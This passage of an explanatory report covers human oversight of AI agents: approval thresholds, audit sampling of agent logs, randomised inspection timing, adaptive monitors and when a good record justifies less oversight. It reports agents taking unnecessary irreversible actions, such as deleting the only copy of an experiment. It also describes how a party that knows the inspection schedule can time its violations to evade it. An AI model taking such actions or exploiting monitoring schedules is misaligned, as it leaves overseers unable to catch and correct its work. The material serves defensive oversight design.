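Two experiments provide estimates of p. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The table includes only Yan's participants who had to approve every action.

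| Experiment and information shown | Harmful requests refused | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 45% | 16 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues: full log in time order | 68% | 39 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues: statement of consequences | 76% | 33 seconds |
| Yan: plain description of the action | 60% | 8 seconds |

More information clearly helped in the first experiment, but the advantage of stating the consequences over showing the full log could be due to chance. Both experiments contained far more harmful requests than a typical run. Someone who sees a harmful request only once in several hundred may be less alert, so p could be lower in a typical run than in the experiments.

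### The irreversible steps in the example run

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. If the same rate applies to the migration agent, about four of its 480 steps can't be reversed. The table gives four invented examples. The value of asking is e × L × p, where e is the run's average of 1 in 600 and p is 0.75.

| Step | Loss if wrong (reviewer-minutes) | Value of asking (reviewer-minutes) |
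|---|---|---|
| Delete the old database | 30,000 | 37.5 |
| Email every customer about the move | 3,000 | 3.8 |
| Cancel the old software licence | 600 | 0.8 |
| Tell a colleague that the migration has started | 10 | 0.01 |

If the reviewer has to interrupt other work and each request takes five minutes, only the deletion needs approval. If the reviewer is already inspecting the agent and a request takes about half a minute, it is worth requesting approval for the customer email and the licence cancellation too, but not for the message to the colleague. The agent should therefore save the email and cancellation requests for the next scheduled inspection, as long as no other work has to wait for them.

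The average error rate understates the risk of the deletion, however, because deleting the old database can be a mistake even if the agent does it perfectly. Suppose the agent misread the date column earlier. Someone can copy the dates again while the old database exists, but after the deletion the correct dates are gone. If the last inspection was 77 minutes ago, there is a 12% chance that an error has begun since then. Even if only one in ten such errors needs the old database to repair, the deletion has a 1.2% chance of causing a permanent loss, about seven times the average error rate.

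A reviewer who sees only the command to delete the database can't detect this problem. Hossain and colleagues studied requests like this, which look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send a file that it has filled with the full invoices. Even when the prompt stated the consequences, participants approved 22 of 80 requests whose harm depended on earlier steps. The supervisor should therefore put a checkpoint immediately before the deletion, so the reviewer inspects the new database before approving the deletion of the old one.

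Reducing the loss from a mistake may be better than asking a human to approve the action. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of whatever an agent is about to overwrite or delete. If restoring the old database took an hour, L would fall from 30,000 to 60 reviewer-minutes, and approval would no longer justify even half a minute of a reviewer's time. A saved copy doesn't help once customers have read an email, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

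### Deciding which steps are irreversible

Supervisors can't rely on the plan to list every irreversible step. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied. None was necessary for the task, and about three-quarters were irreversible. In one run, an agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment because it had run out of disk space. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

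Attaching the approval rule to the agent's tools is safer because the rule then also covers unplanned steps. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

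Having an agent ask before every action is not a safe default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer. In 31 reports, a few of which were also among those 80, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do.

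People who write their own rules still tend to choose "ask". Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. The approval condition would lead to "allow" for most steps and "ask" for only a few. "Never" suits a step such as deleting the old database, which a person can do in a minute after checking the new one.

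## Audit sampling: how many steps to read

Even if a person approves the few irreversible steps in the example run, more than 470 other steps don't require review. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's invoices and payments, so they read a sample. The sample size depends mostly on how many of the items are bad.

### Finding at least one bad step

Discovery sampling suits an auditor who expects to find nothing wrong and would act on a single bad item. Suppose a run has N steps, D of them are bad, and the reviewer reads n at random. If C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N, then C(N − D, n) of the possible samples contain no bad step. The chance of reading at least one bad step is therefore

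1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from an American national laboratory, uses this formula to determine how many patches of a building to test for contamination. The formula assumes that the inspector chooses items at random and judges each one correctly. The table applies it to the 480 steps of the example run.

| Bad steps in the run | Chance that 48 random steps include one | Steps to read for a 95% chance |
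|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 456 |
| 2 | 19% | 373 |
| 5 | 41% | 216 |
| 10 | 65% | 124 |
| 24 | 93% | 55 |

Aslam, Popa and Rivest give an approximate formula that election officials can work out on a hand-held calculator. To have a chance c of catching at least one bad item, an auditor reads (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)) items, rounded up. The formula gives the exact answer in every row of the table.

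Most of these samples are too large for a reviewer with other work to do. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked every action and claim in 20 trajectories, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each one. At that pace, checking 216 steps takes 36 to 72 minutes, which is longer than the 30 minutes needed for all six five-minute inspections of the example run. Looking for a single wrong address would take up to two and a half hours.

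When a reviewer samples from a very large number of steps, reading one hardly changes the share of bad steps, v, among the rest. The chance of finding at least one bad step in n randomly chosen steps is then 1 − (1 − v)^n. American food inspectors use this formula, set out in FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply it to AI companies, where they propose that auditors question researchers about work that AI did for them, to check that some human understands it. If the researchers would fail on a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues advise auditors to look for warning signs as well.

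### Errors that leave many traces

The misread date column is much easier to find than a wrong address because it spoils every record the agent moves afterwards. Suppose the agent misreads the column at step 90 of 480 and each later step moves more records. The error then affects 390 steps, and two steps chosen at random have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. The last record moved will also contain the error, so a reviewer who recognises a wrong date can find it by checking that record alone.

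The reviewer can then find where the error began by checking a record from the middle of the run. If its date is right, the error began later; if not, it began earlier. Each check halves the part of the log left to search, so nine checks are enough for 480 steps.

A reviewer who inspects a run at the end has to check the work itself, because the agent's last step may look fine. Rahman and colleagues found that in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the final step was correct when judged on its own. A migration agent might finish by correctly counting the records it has moved, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the count whether the dates in those records were right.

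Reviewers also have reason to keep reading after they find one error. A reviewer who corrects the dates may still have missed a wrong address. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 failed runs.

### What 100 clean steps show

Suppose a reviewer reads n steps and finds nothing wrong. If the steps are independent and each is bad with probability r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit on r is the value that makes this chance 5%, because a higher error rate would produce a clean sample even less often. Taking logarithms of (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − r) = −2.996. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

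r ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a reviewer who finds no errors in 100 steps can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Auditors rely on similar numbers. According to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of American public companies, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true deviation rate above 5% is acceptably low.

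A rate of 3% would still mean about 14 bad steps in the example run. The discovery formula gives a slightly lower limit, because the reviewer has already cleared 100 of the 480 steps. With 95% confidence, at most 12 of the other 380 are bad.

Confirming a low error rate requires far more reading. Showing that an agent makes fewer than one serious error in 600 steps, the rate in the example run, takes reading about 1,800 steps, or nearly four complete runs, and finding no serious errors. An agent with exactly that rate would complete 1,800 steps without a serious error only 5% of the time, so only a much better agent is likely to pass. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that work on networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that fewer than 1% of runs cause damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading about a hundred traces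 to learn what kinds of failure occur, but warns that this is too few for a stable estimate of how often a rare failure occurs.

### Why steps from one run are not independent

The limit of 12 bad steps depends only on choosing the sample at random, so it holds for this log even if errors come in clusters. The 3% limit on the agent's error rate in other runs also requires the steps to be independent, which steps from the same run are not.

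Rahman and colleagues found that software agents' wrong steps cluster. The chance of a wrong step was 3% after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. If each step depends only on the one before, about 4.8% of steps are wrong overall. The chance that 100 steps are all correct is then 0.7% if each comes from a separate run, but 4.7% if they are consecutive steps in one run. Because clustered errors leave long clean stretches between them, a clean stretch is weaker evidence of a low error rate than the same number of clean steps from separate runs.

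Mistakes cluster partly because earlier ones can lead a model to make more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum and inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected, so in current agents it may matter more that later steps build on the results of earlier mistakes. Rahman and colleagues used language models to separate new mistakes from consequences of earlier ones, and found that the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

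Reading steps that are far apart reduces the effect of clusters, but steps from one run still share the same database and instructions. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of steps by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number read from each run and ρ is the correlation between steps in the same run. Kaur applies this correction to safety tests whose prompts are variations on a few templates.

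Suppose ρ is 0.1. Ten steps from each of ten runs then count as about 53 independent steps, and if none contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate is just under 6%. A hundred error-free steps from a single run count as only about nine, and the limit rises to 28%. Kaur describes putting the corrected number into the usual formula as a first approximation, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent in general certainly learns more from a few steps in each of many runs than from many steps in one.

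According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 error-free items, and invoices from one supplier's template do not count as independent. Similarly, a migration agent that converts 3,000 addresses with one rule has passed something closer to one test than 3,000.

### Reviewers who miss errors

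An auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement. PCAOB includes this in "nonsampling risk", which a larger sample does not remove. (An amended version of the paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.)

Suppose a reviewer has an independent 70% chance of noticing each bad step they read. With five bad steps in the example run, reading 216 steps gives an 85% chance of noticing at least one, instead of 95%. The reviewer would need to read 309 steps to reach 95%. With only one bad step, the chance cannot exceed 70% even if they read the whole log. The rule of three becomes 3/(pn), where p is the detection probability, so if the reviewer notices no errors in 100 steps, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.3% instead of 3%.

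If all five bad steps contain the same mistake, the reviewer will probably recognise either all of them or none. If the reviewer has a 70% chance of recognising that kind of mistake, reading 216 steps gives only a 67% chance of noticing it, and reading all 480 gives 70%. The remedy is a different kind of check, as it is when repeated inspections miss the same errors.

PCAOB's appendix calculates the chance that independent checks all miss a problem by multiplying their individual chances of missing it. Suppose a program that compares the two databases has a 50% chance of revealing the five bad steps. A perfect reader can then accept a 10% chance of missing them and still keep the overall risk at 5%, which means reading 177 steps instead of 216.

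### Reading by possible damage

Auditors rarely give every item the same chance of selection. Under the PCAOB standard, they individually examine any item too important to leave to chance, such as one where a misstatement could by itself exceed the total misstatement they will tolerate. They can then divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group (stratified sampling). Grouping can reduce the number of items they need to read.

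Monetary-unit sampling selects each item with a probability proportional to its value. The auditor treats an account as a line of dollars, picks dollars at regular intervals from a random starting point, and examines the items they belong to. A $10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes this as a case of sampling in proportion to the largest error an item could contain. In accounts, the largest possible error is the item's recorded value, and in elections it is the number of votes that could be wrong in a batch of ballots.

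For an agent's steps, the limit is the damage one wrong step could do. Suppose the reviewer of the example run sets aside the four irreversible steps and has time to read 50 of the other 476. The damage figures are invented.

| Kind of step | Number of steps | Most damage from one wrong step (reviewer-minutes) | Read in a simple random sample, on average | Read in proportion to possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
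| Change a conversion rule | 16 | 300 | 2 | 16 |
| Write customer records | 160 | 15 | 17 | 30 |
| Only read or search | 300 | 1 | 31 | 4 |

The possible damage totals 7,500 reviewer-minutes, an average of 150 for each of the 50 readings. Each of the 16 changes to a conversion rule could do 300 reviewer-minutes of damage, twice that average, so the reviewer reads all of them. The reviewer divides the other 34 readings between the two remaining groups in proportion to their possible damage, which totals 2,700 reviewer-minutes, or about 79 per reading. The 50 steps account for about 70% of the possible damage, compared with about 11% for a simple random sample.

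The supervisor could also multiply each figure by the chance that the step is wrong. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tests a similar method for choosing which test scenarios to run on an agent. It considers both how likely a scenario is to fail and how much the failure would matter, and updates its estimates after each trial. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester who already knew the failures could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. Reading a log is a different task, but a reviewer who ignores possible damage wastes effort in the same way.

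Sampling by damage fails if the labels are wrong. In the table, a step that the supervisor has mistakenly labelled "only read or search" has about a 1% chance of being read. As with approvals, grouping steps by the tool used is therefore safer than grouping them by the agent's description of what it did. The PCAOB requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, and the four readings in the last group give its steps that opportunity.

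Sampling an agent's steps cannot reveal work it never did. The PCAOB likewise notes that an auditor cannot find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones. If an agent moving customers to a new database skips 200 of them, its log contains no steps for those customers. The reviewer has to pick customers from the old database and look for them in the new one.

### Finding errors and estimating how many there are

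A sample that is good for finding errors can give a misleading idea of how common they are. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing which tasks to test an agent on. Random selection ranked best on average for estimating the success rate, but choosing tasks that a language model rated difficult found failures sooner.

A reviewer can do both if they know each step's chance of selection. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors project the errors in each group separately and add the results. If two of the 30 record-writing steps in the sample are wrong, the best estimate is about 11 wrong steps among all 160. A reviewer who picks steps because they look suspicious doesn't know those chances, so they can't project errors this way. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose part of their audits at random to follow trends.

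*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate the share of a company's money that is misstated, with a valid limit on the error even when predictions influence which transactions are sampled. An AI system's predictions about each transaction can guide the sampling if they are accurate enough. An automated judge could help choose which steps to read from an agent's log in the same way.

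Researchers already combine automated judges with human checks of a sample. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screen, used an AI system to label the agents' actions. Human experts checked 3,487 of the 34,767 actions to see how far they agreed with the labels. The sample included at least one run from every combination of model, type of instruction and scenario.

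Where human labels come from can matter more than how many there are. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated correcting an automated judge with human labels for a random 12% of the runs under study. The average error was about a quarter of the error with 4,800 separate calibration labels. A supervisor should therefore be wary of a judge validated only on other work.

Reviewers can also save time by reading less where the judge is reliable, but the saving may be modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers one group of items where the judge's ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings and another where they explain 10%. Shifting human reviews towards the 10% group reduced the total number needed by at most 12.9%.

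### Fixed and random times

A reviewer can randomize when to inspect as well as which steps to read. A fixed schedule can coincide with a cycle in the work, as it did with the looping agent, and bias the sample. Suppose the migration agent spends the first 45 minutes of every hour copying records and the last 15 checking totals. A reviewer who looks at the current step at ten minutes to each hour sees only checking, however many hours they sample, although three-quarters of the work is copying.

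One remedy is to choose the first time at random and inspect at regular intervals after that. *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020) defines systematic sampling this way, and the PCAOB accepts it as a form of random selection. Over many runs, the reviewer will see copying three-quarters of the time. But in any single run, all eight hourly inspections still fall in the same phase. Stratified-random timing avoids this by choosing a separate random moment in each hour, so the chance that all eight inspections miss the copying is about 1 in 65,000.

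Inspecting at random times lengthens the average delay before someone finds an error. The table compares three schedules that each average one inspection every 80 minutes. It uses the costs of the example run and ignores the end of the run.

| Schedule | Average delay | Inspections plus expected loss (reviewer-minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Every 80 minutes | 40 minutes | 7.8 |
| One random moment in each 80-minute block | 47 minutes | 8.4 |
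| Completely random moments | 80 minutes | 11.8 |

Completely random inspections do worst because they leave some long gaps, and an error is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. Choosing one moment in each block limits the length of the gaps, so it adds only about five reviewer-minutes over eight hours.

With a complete log, the reviewer can avoid even that by inspecting every 80 minutes and reading a random sample of the steps taken since the last inspection. Random inspection times are useful mainly for checking things the log does not record, such as how fast the new database responds to customers.

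### When the inspected party can respond

The other reason to inspect at random times is that people and organisations may change their behaviour if they know when an inspection is coming. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications, including auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

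In a small example, an inspector has one inspection to use over two days. A factory can exceed its pollution limit on one of the days, and it knows whether the inspector has already visited. If a violation goes undetected, the factory gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. These payoffs are reversed if the violation is detected, and both get 0 if the factory complies. The table gives the inspector's payoff for each choice on the first day, assuming both make their best choice on the second.

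| | Factory complies on day one | Factory violates on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits on day one | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

Let p be the chance that the inspector visits on the first day. If the factory violates that day, its expected gain is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. If it complies that day, it gains 1 on the second day if the inspector has already visited and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is p. The two are equal when p is one-third, and the factory then expects to gain one-third either way. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, the inspector uses this value of p and the factory violates on the first day with probability one-third.

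The inspector randomises because the factory would gain 1 if it knew the day of the visit. Tossing a coin is better but not ideal, because the factory would still gain one-half by waiting. The inspector should favour the second day, since an early visit leaves no inspection for later.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the general problem for any number of periods and inspections. He also studies an inspector who publicly commits to the probabilities but not to the dates. If being caught is worse for the inspected party than complying, and a violation harms the inspector even when detected, the inspected party complies for as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. A supervisor can therefore announce how often inspections happen on average without giving up their benefit.

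Inspections can also change people's behavior for the better. Bodkin and colleagues expect researchers to take more care to understand AI-written work if an auditor might ask them about it. They cite earlier experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

The game does not describe ordinary mistakes. The migration agent is no more likely to misread a date column just after an inspection than just before one, so inspecting at a fixed interval finds that error soonest on average. A supervisor who is unsure whether the timing affects the agent's behaviour can inspect at one random moment in each block, which adds about five reviewer-minutes in the example run.

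## Changing the schedule as evidence comes in

With almost every schedule described so far, a supervisor could set the inspection times before the run begins. But a reviewer learns something about the agent at each inspection, and should come back sooner after finding it close to trouble than after finding it working well. Conditional sampling means choosing when to inspect next based on what the last inspection showed. A supervisor can do this within one run, and can also adjust how much to read as an agent builds up a record over many runs.

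### How long to wait after a reading

Suppose a reviewer scores how far the migration agent has drifted from its plan, and each score takes several minutes of reading. The scores follow a bell curve around an average of 0. They are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores typically spread, and the limit for acceptable drift is 2. In the 1966 NASA report by Senders and colleagues, Elkind worked out how long an observer can wait after any score before checking again.

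His rule uses the signal's autocorrelation, ρ, which is the correlation between two readings taken some time apart. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the older reading loses its relevance. If the last score was y, the best forecast of a later score is ρy, and the forecast's error has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The reviewer sets a tolerance, which is the acceptable chance that the score will be past the limit L at the next look. Let n be the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with that probability. For a tolerance of 1%, n is 2.33. The chance reaches the tolerance when

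ρy + n√(1 − ρ²) = L.

Solving for ρ, and taking the larger solution because the correlation reaches it first, gives

ρ = (yL + n√(y² + n² − L²)) / (y² + n²).

The reviewer looks again when the correlation has fallen to this value. Suppose it falls exponentially with a correlation time of two hours, so that ρ = e^(−t/2) after t hours. After an average score, y is 0 and the formula gives ρ = 0.51, so the wait is −2 × ln 0.51 hours, or about 80 minutes.

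| Last drift score | Correlation at the next look | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 0 | 0.51 | 80 minutes |
| 1 | 0.88 | 16 minutes |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 3 minutes |

The waits are proportional to the correlation time, which the supervisor has to estimate from earlier runs. If the true correlation time were one hour instead of two, the chance of being past the limit would be 1.9% after the 80-minute wait and 2.7% after the 16-minute one.

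Even with the right correlation time, the 1% is only the chance that the score is over the limit at the next look. The score could cross the limit and return before then. If it varies continuously, the chance that it crosses during the 80 minutes is about 3.5%. The difference becomes extreme if the reviewer tolerates a 2.3% chance. A score like this is above 2 about 2.3% of the time, so after an average reading the reviewer would never need to look again, even though the score would certainly cross the limit eventually. At the next look, the log would show any earlier crossing, but the damage might have been growing for an hour.

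Another contributor to the report, Grignetti, proposed a rule that needs no tolerance. The observer looks when the chance of being past the limit is highest, which happens when ρ = y/L. That is 83 minutes after a score of 1, when the chance is 4.2%, and 35 minutes after a score of 1.5, when the chance is 9%. This rule requires fewer looks than Elkind's, but it suits only limits that the agent can exceed for a while without much harm.

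### What an inspection reveals about the hazard

The misread date column would not change the drift score, so Elkind's rule would not detect it. If errors like this begin at a known, constant rate, an inspection that finds none is no reason to delay the next one, because the agent is as likely to go wrong in the next hour as it was in the first.

The result does matter if the reviewer doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose again that half of a company's databases are tidy, with a hazard of 0.02 per hour, and half are messy, with a hazard of 0.5. The average hazard is 0.26 per hour. The square-root rule then gives a first interval of 48 minutes, using the example run's costs. The table shows how the interval changes if the reviewer updates the chance that the database is messy and uses the new average hazard.

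| What the reviewer has found | Chance that the database is messy | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 48 minutes |
| An error at the first inspection | 95% | 35 minutes |
| No errors in four hours | 13% | 86 minutes |
| No errors in seven hours | 3% | 129 minutes |

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors in either kind of database, the chance that the database is messy after four hours in which the reviewer finds no errors is 28% instead of 13%, so the reviewer should lengthen the interval more slowly.

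### Cadence: an automated monitor that adapts

*Cadence* (Wang et al., October 2026) tested fixed and adaptive schedules on coding agents. In the fixed-schedule experiment described earlier, the agent fixed 24% of the 155 bugs it had failed to fix alone when it received advice every 3 steps, and 14% when it received advice every 15. It still fixed most of the 145 bugs it had fixed alone at every interval tested.

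The researchers sorted the bugs by a single unmonitored run, so a bug that the agent fixes half the time could have been placed in either group. The agent might have fixed some of the rescued bugs on a second attempt without advice, and the advice did not necessarily cause its failures on bugs it had fixed before. Comparing the shortest and longest intervals avoids part of this problem because both used the same bugs, but the extra advice from a stronger model may still account for some of the difference.

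A supervisor doesn't know in advance which group a task belongs to. The adaptive version of *Cadence* therefore starts with an interval of 5 steps and lengthens it by 2 after each inspection that finds the agent more or less on track, up to 20. If the monitor judges that the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, it discards the proposed step and returns to an interval of 5. The table gives results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the monitored versions could advise the agent and discard its proposed steps.

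| Schedule | Bugs fixed | Inspections per task |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 17.0% | 0 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Adaptive, adding 2 steps | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| Adaptive, adding 6 steps | 34.0% | 4.4 |

The standard adaptive schedule did as well as inspecting every 5 steps, with about a quarter fewer inspections. Inspecting every 3 steps fixed slightly more bugs, but the difference could be due to chance. Lengthening the interval between inspections by 6 steps at a time instead of 2 lost most of the advantage over inspecting every 7 steps, so how fast the interval grows may matter as much as whether the schedule adapts.

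These results support inspecting again sooner after finding a problem, but they are little help in choosing the right interval for a person. If the agent takes one step a minute and each inspection takes five minutes, a person who inspected every 3 steps would spend longer inspecting than the agent spent working. The monitor also saw each proposed step before the agent carried it out, which a person inspecting a running agent usually doesn't.

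The monitor's mistakes are also relevant to human inspectors. The researchers examined 284 failures and blamed the monitor for 58% of them, mostly because it misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice. In 23 cases, the agent finished before the first inspection was due. An adaptive schedule can't change until an inspection provides evidence, so the first one should come early.

### Dodge's plan for a series of jobs

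Factories faced the same problem with production lines, where an inspector wants to check less while quality is good and more when it falls. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) reviews the solution Harold Dodge published in 1943. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, then checks only a fraction f of items, chosen without bias. As soon as the inspector finds a bad item, they go back to checking every item until i in a row are good again.

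For an agent, an item could be a finished job, such as answering one customer's request. If each job has an independent chance r of being wrong, the share that the reviewer reads in the long run is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − r)^i).

Suppose i is 50 and f is 0.1. With an error rate of 1%, the reviewer reads an average of 65 jobs before finding 50 correct ones in a row. They then sample from an average of 1,000 jobs, reading 100, before they find another bad one. They therefore read about 165 of every 1,065 jobs, or 16%. With an error rate of 5%, full reading lasts for an average of 240 jobs and sampling for 200, so the reviewer reads 59% of jobs.

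| Agent's error rate | Share of jobs read | Error rate after the reviewer's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer notices and corrects every error they read. It never rises above about 2.2%, because the reviewer reads more when the agent makes more errors. The plan catches a much smaller share of a good agent's errors. At an error rate of 1%, about 84% of the errors still get through.

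The 2.2% limit also depends on control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant, independent chance that each item is bad. Without control, the plan protects much less. Hryniewicz describes an "evil demon" that knows which stage the inspection has reached. It produces 50 good items to end the full check, then only bad ones until the inspector finds one. On average, nine bad items get through before that happens, so 9 of every 60 items, or 15%, are bad and undetected.

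A variation by Derman and colleagues lowers this worst case to 8.4%. The inspector divides the items into groups of ten and checks one at random from each group. If that item is bad, they check the other nine before going back to full inspection. A reviewer can do the same with an agent's jobs, as long as the jobs can still be corrected.

An agent whose model has just changed is a more realistic danger than a demon. Suppose its error rate jumps from almost zero to 5% while the reviewer is reading one job in ten. On average, the agent will finish 200 more jobs before the reviewer finds a bad one. The reviewer will have read about 20 of them, and nine other bad jobs will have got through. A higher error rate would shorten the wait but not change the average number of bad jobs missed, which depends only on f, the fraction of jobs the reviewer reads.

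The plan can also require too much checking, since one isolated error sends the reviewer back to reading everything. Dodge and Torrey therefore proposed a version that returns to full checking only if a second bad item turns up soon after the first. Lieberman and Solomon suggested lowering the sampled share in stages as good results accumulate. The industry standard *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes a version for short production runs that requires fewer good items in a row before sampling begins.

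None of these plans suits the example run if each item is a whole run. About 55% of such runs contain a serious error, so the reviewer would practically never see 50 good ones in a row. The reviewer could instead count each step or table of records as an item, but errors in one run often share a cause, so the items would not be independent.

### When a good record justifies less oversight

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. Their guidance on agents recommends relaxing approval requirements based on an agent's demonstrated performance, instead of granting autonomy by default. Some systems already work this way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs. They can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without asking, but a person must approve every job they submit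 until there is evidence that they can submit jobs reliably without correction.

A supervisor who follows this advice needs a threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports one practitioner's suggestion to stop requiring approval for a type of action once people approve about 95% of the requests unchanged. It notes that the suggestion is not based on any measurement. The approval rate also depends on how well the reviewer catches harmful requests. Suppose one request in ten is harmful, and the reviewer refuses 45% of the harmful ones, the lowest rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Even if the reviewer approves every harmless request, the overall approval rate is 95.5%, which meets the threshold.

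*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes counting, for each skill, how many of an agent's outputs needed human correction, and requiring a person to authorise any promotion. A low count doesn't prove that the agent is reliable, because a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully also makes no corrections. Before relaxing oversight, the supervisor could ask a second person to re-read a random sample of the outputs that the first reviewer accepted.

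A good record is weakest as evidence against rare, severe errors. By the rule of three, 50 jobs without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 6%. That might be enough for work that someone can easily redo, but not for deleting the old database. With the example run's costs, requiring approval for that deletion is worthwhile unless the chance of an error is below about 1 in 4,500. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 13,500 independent deletions without a mistake. For cancelling the software licence, it would take about 270 cancellations, which a large company might conceivably reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends permanent approval for irreversible actions, and these numbers support that for the most damaging ones.

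The record may also be good only because nothing has tested the agent's weakness. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that software can pass repeated tests because they never reach the conditions in which it fails, or because the checker doesn't recognise failures. Fifty successful migrations of databases that write dates with the month first don't show how the agent handles one that puts the day first.

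### After an error or an upgrade

After a reviewer finds an error and someone changes the agent's instructions to prevent it, the supervisor has to decide whether the old record still counts. Dodge's plan starts again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work recommending that assessors keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix made no difference.

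Suppose the supervisor wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%, and the first error comes in the twentieth job. Restarting the count after the error would then require 100 error-free jobs. Keeping the first twenty jobs in the count would require about 138 more error-free jobs, because one error in 158 jobs gives the same upper limit on the error rate as none in 100. If the error had come in the ninetieth job, keeping the earlier jobs would have required only 68 more, so restarting would have been the stricter choice.

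*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) is far stricter than either. It allows for several types of failure and assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's prior knowledge. Under those assumptions, no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure restores 95% confidence. Few supervisors need that standard for office work where mistakes can be undone, but where an agent could cause severe harm, the result is a reason to keep requiring approval instead of waiting for a better record.

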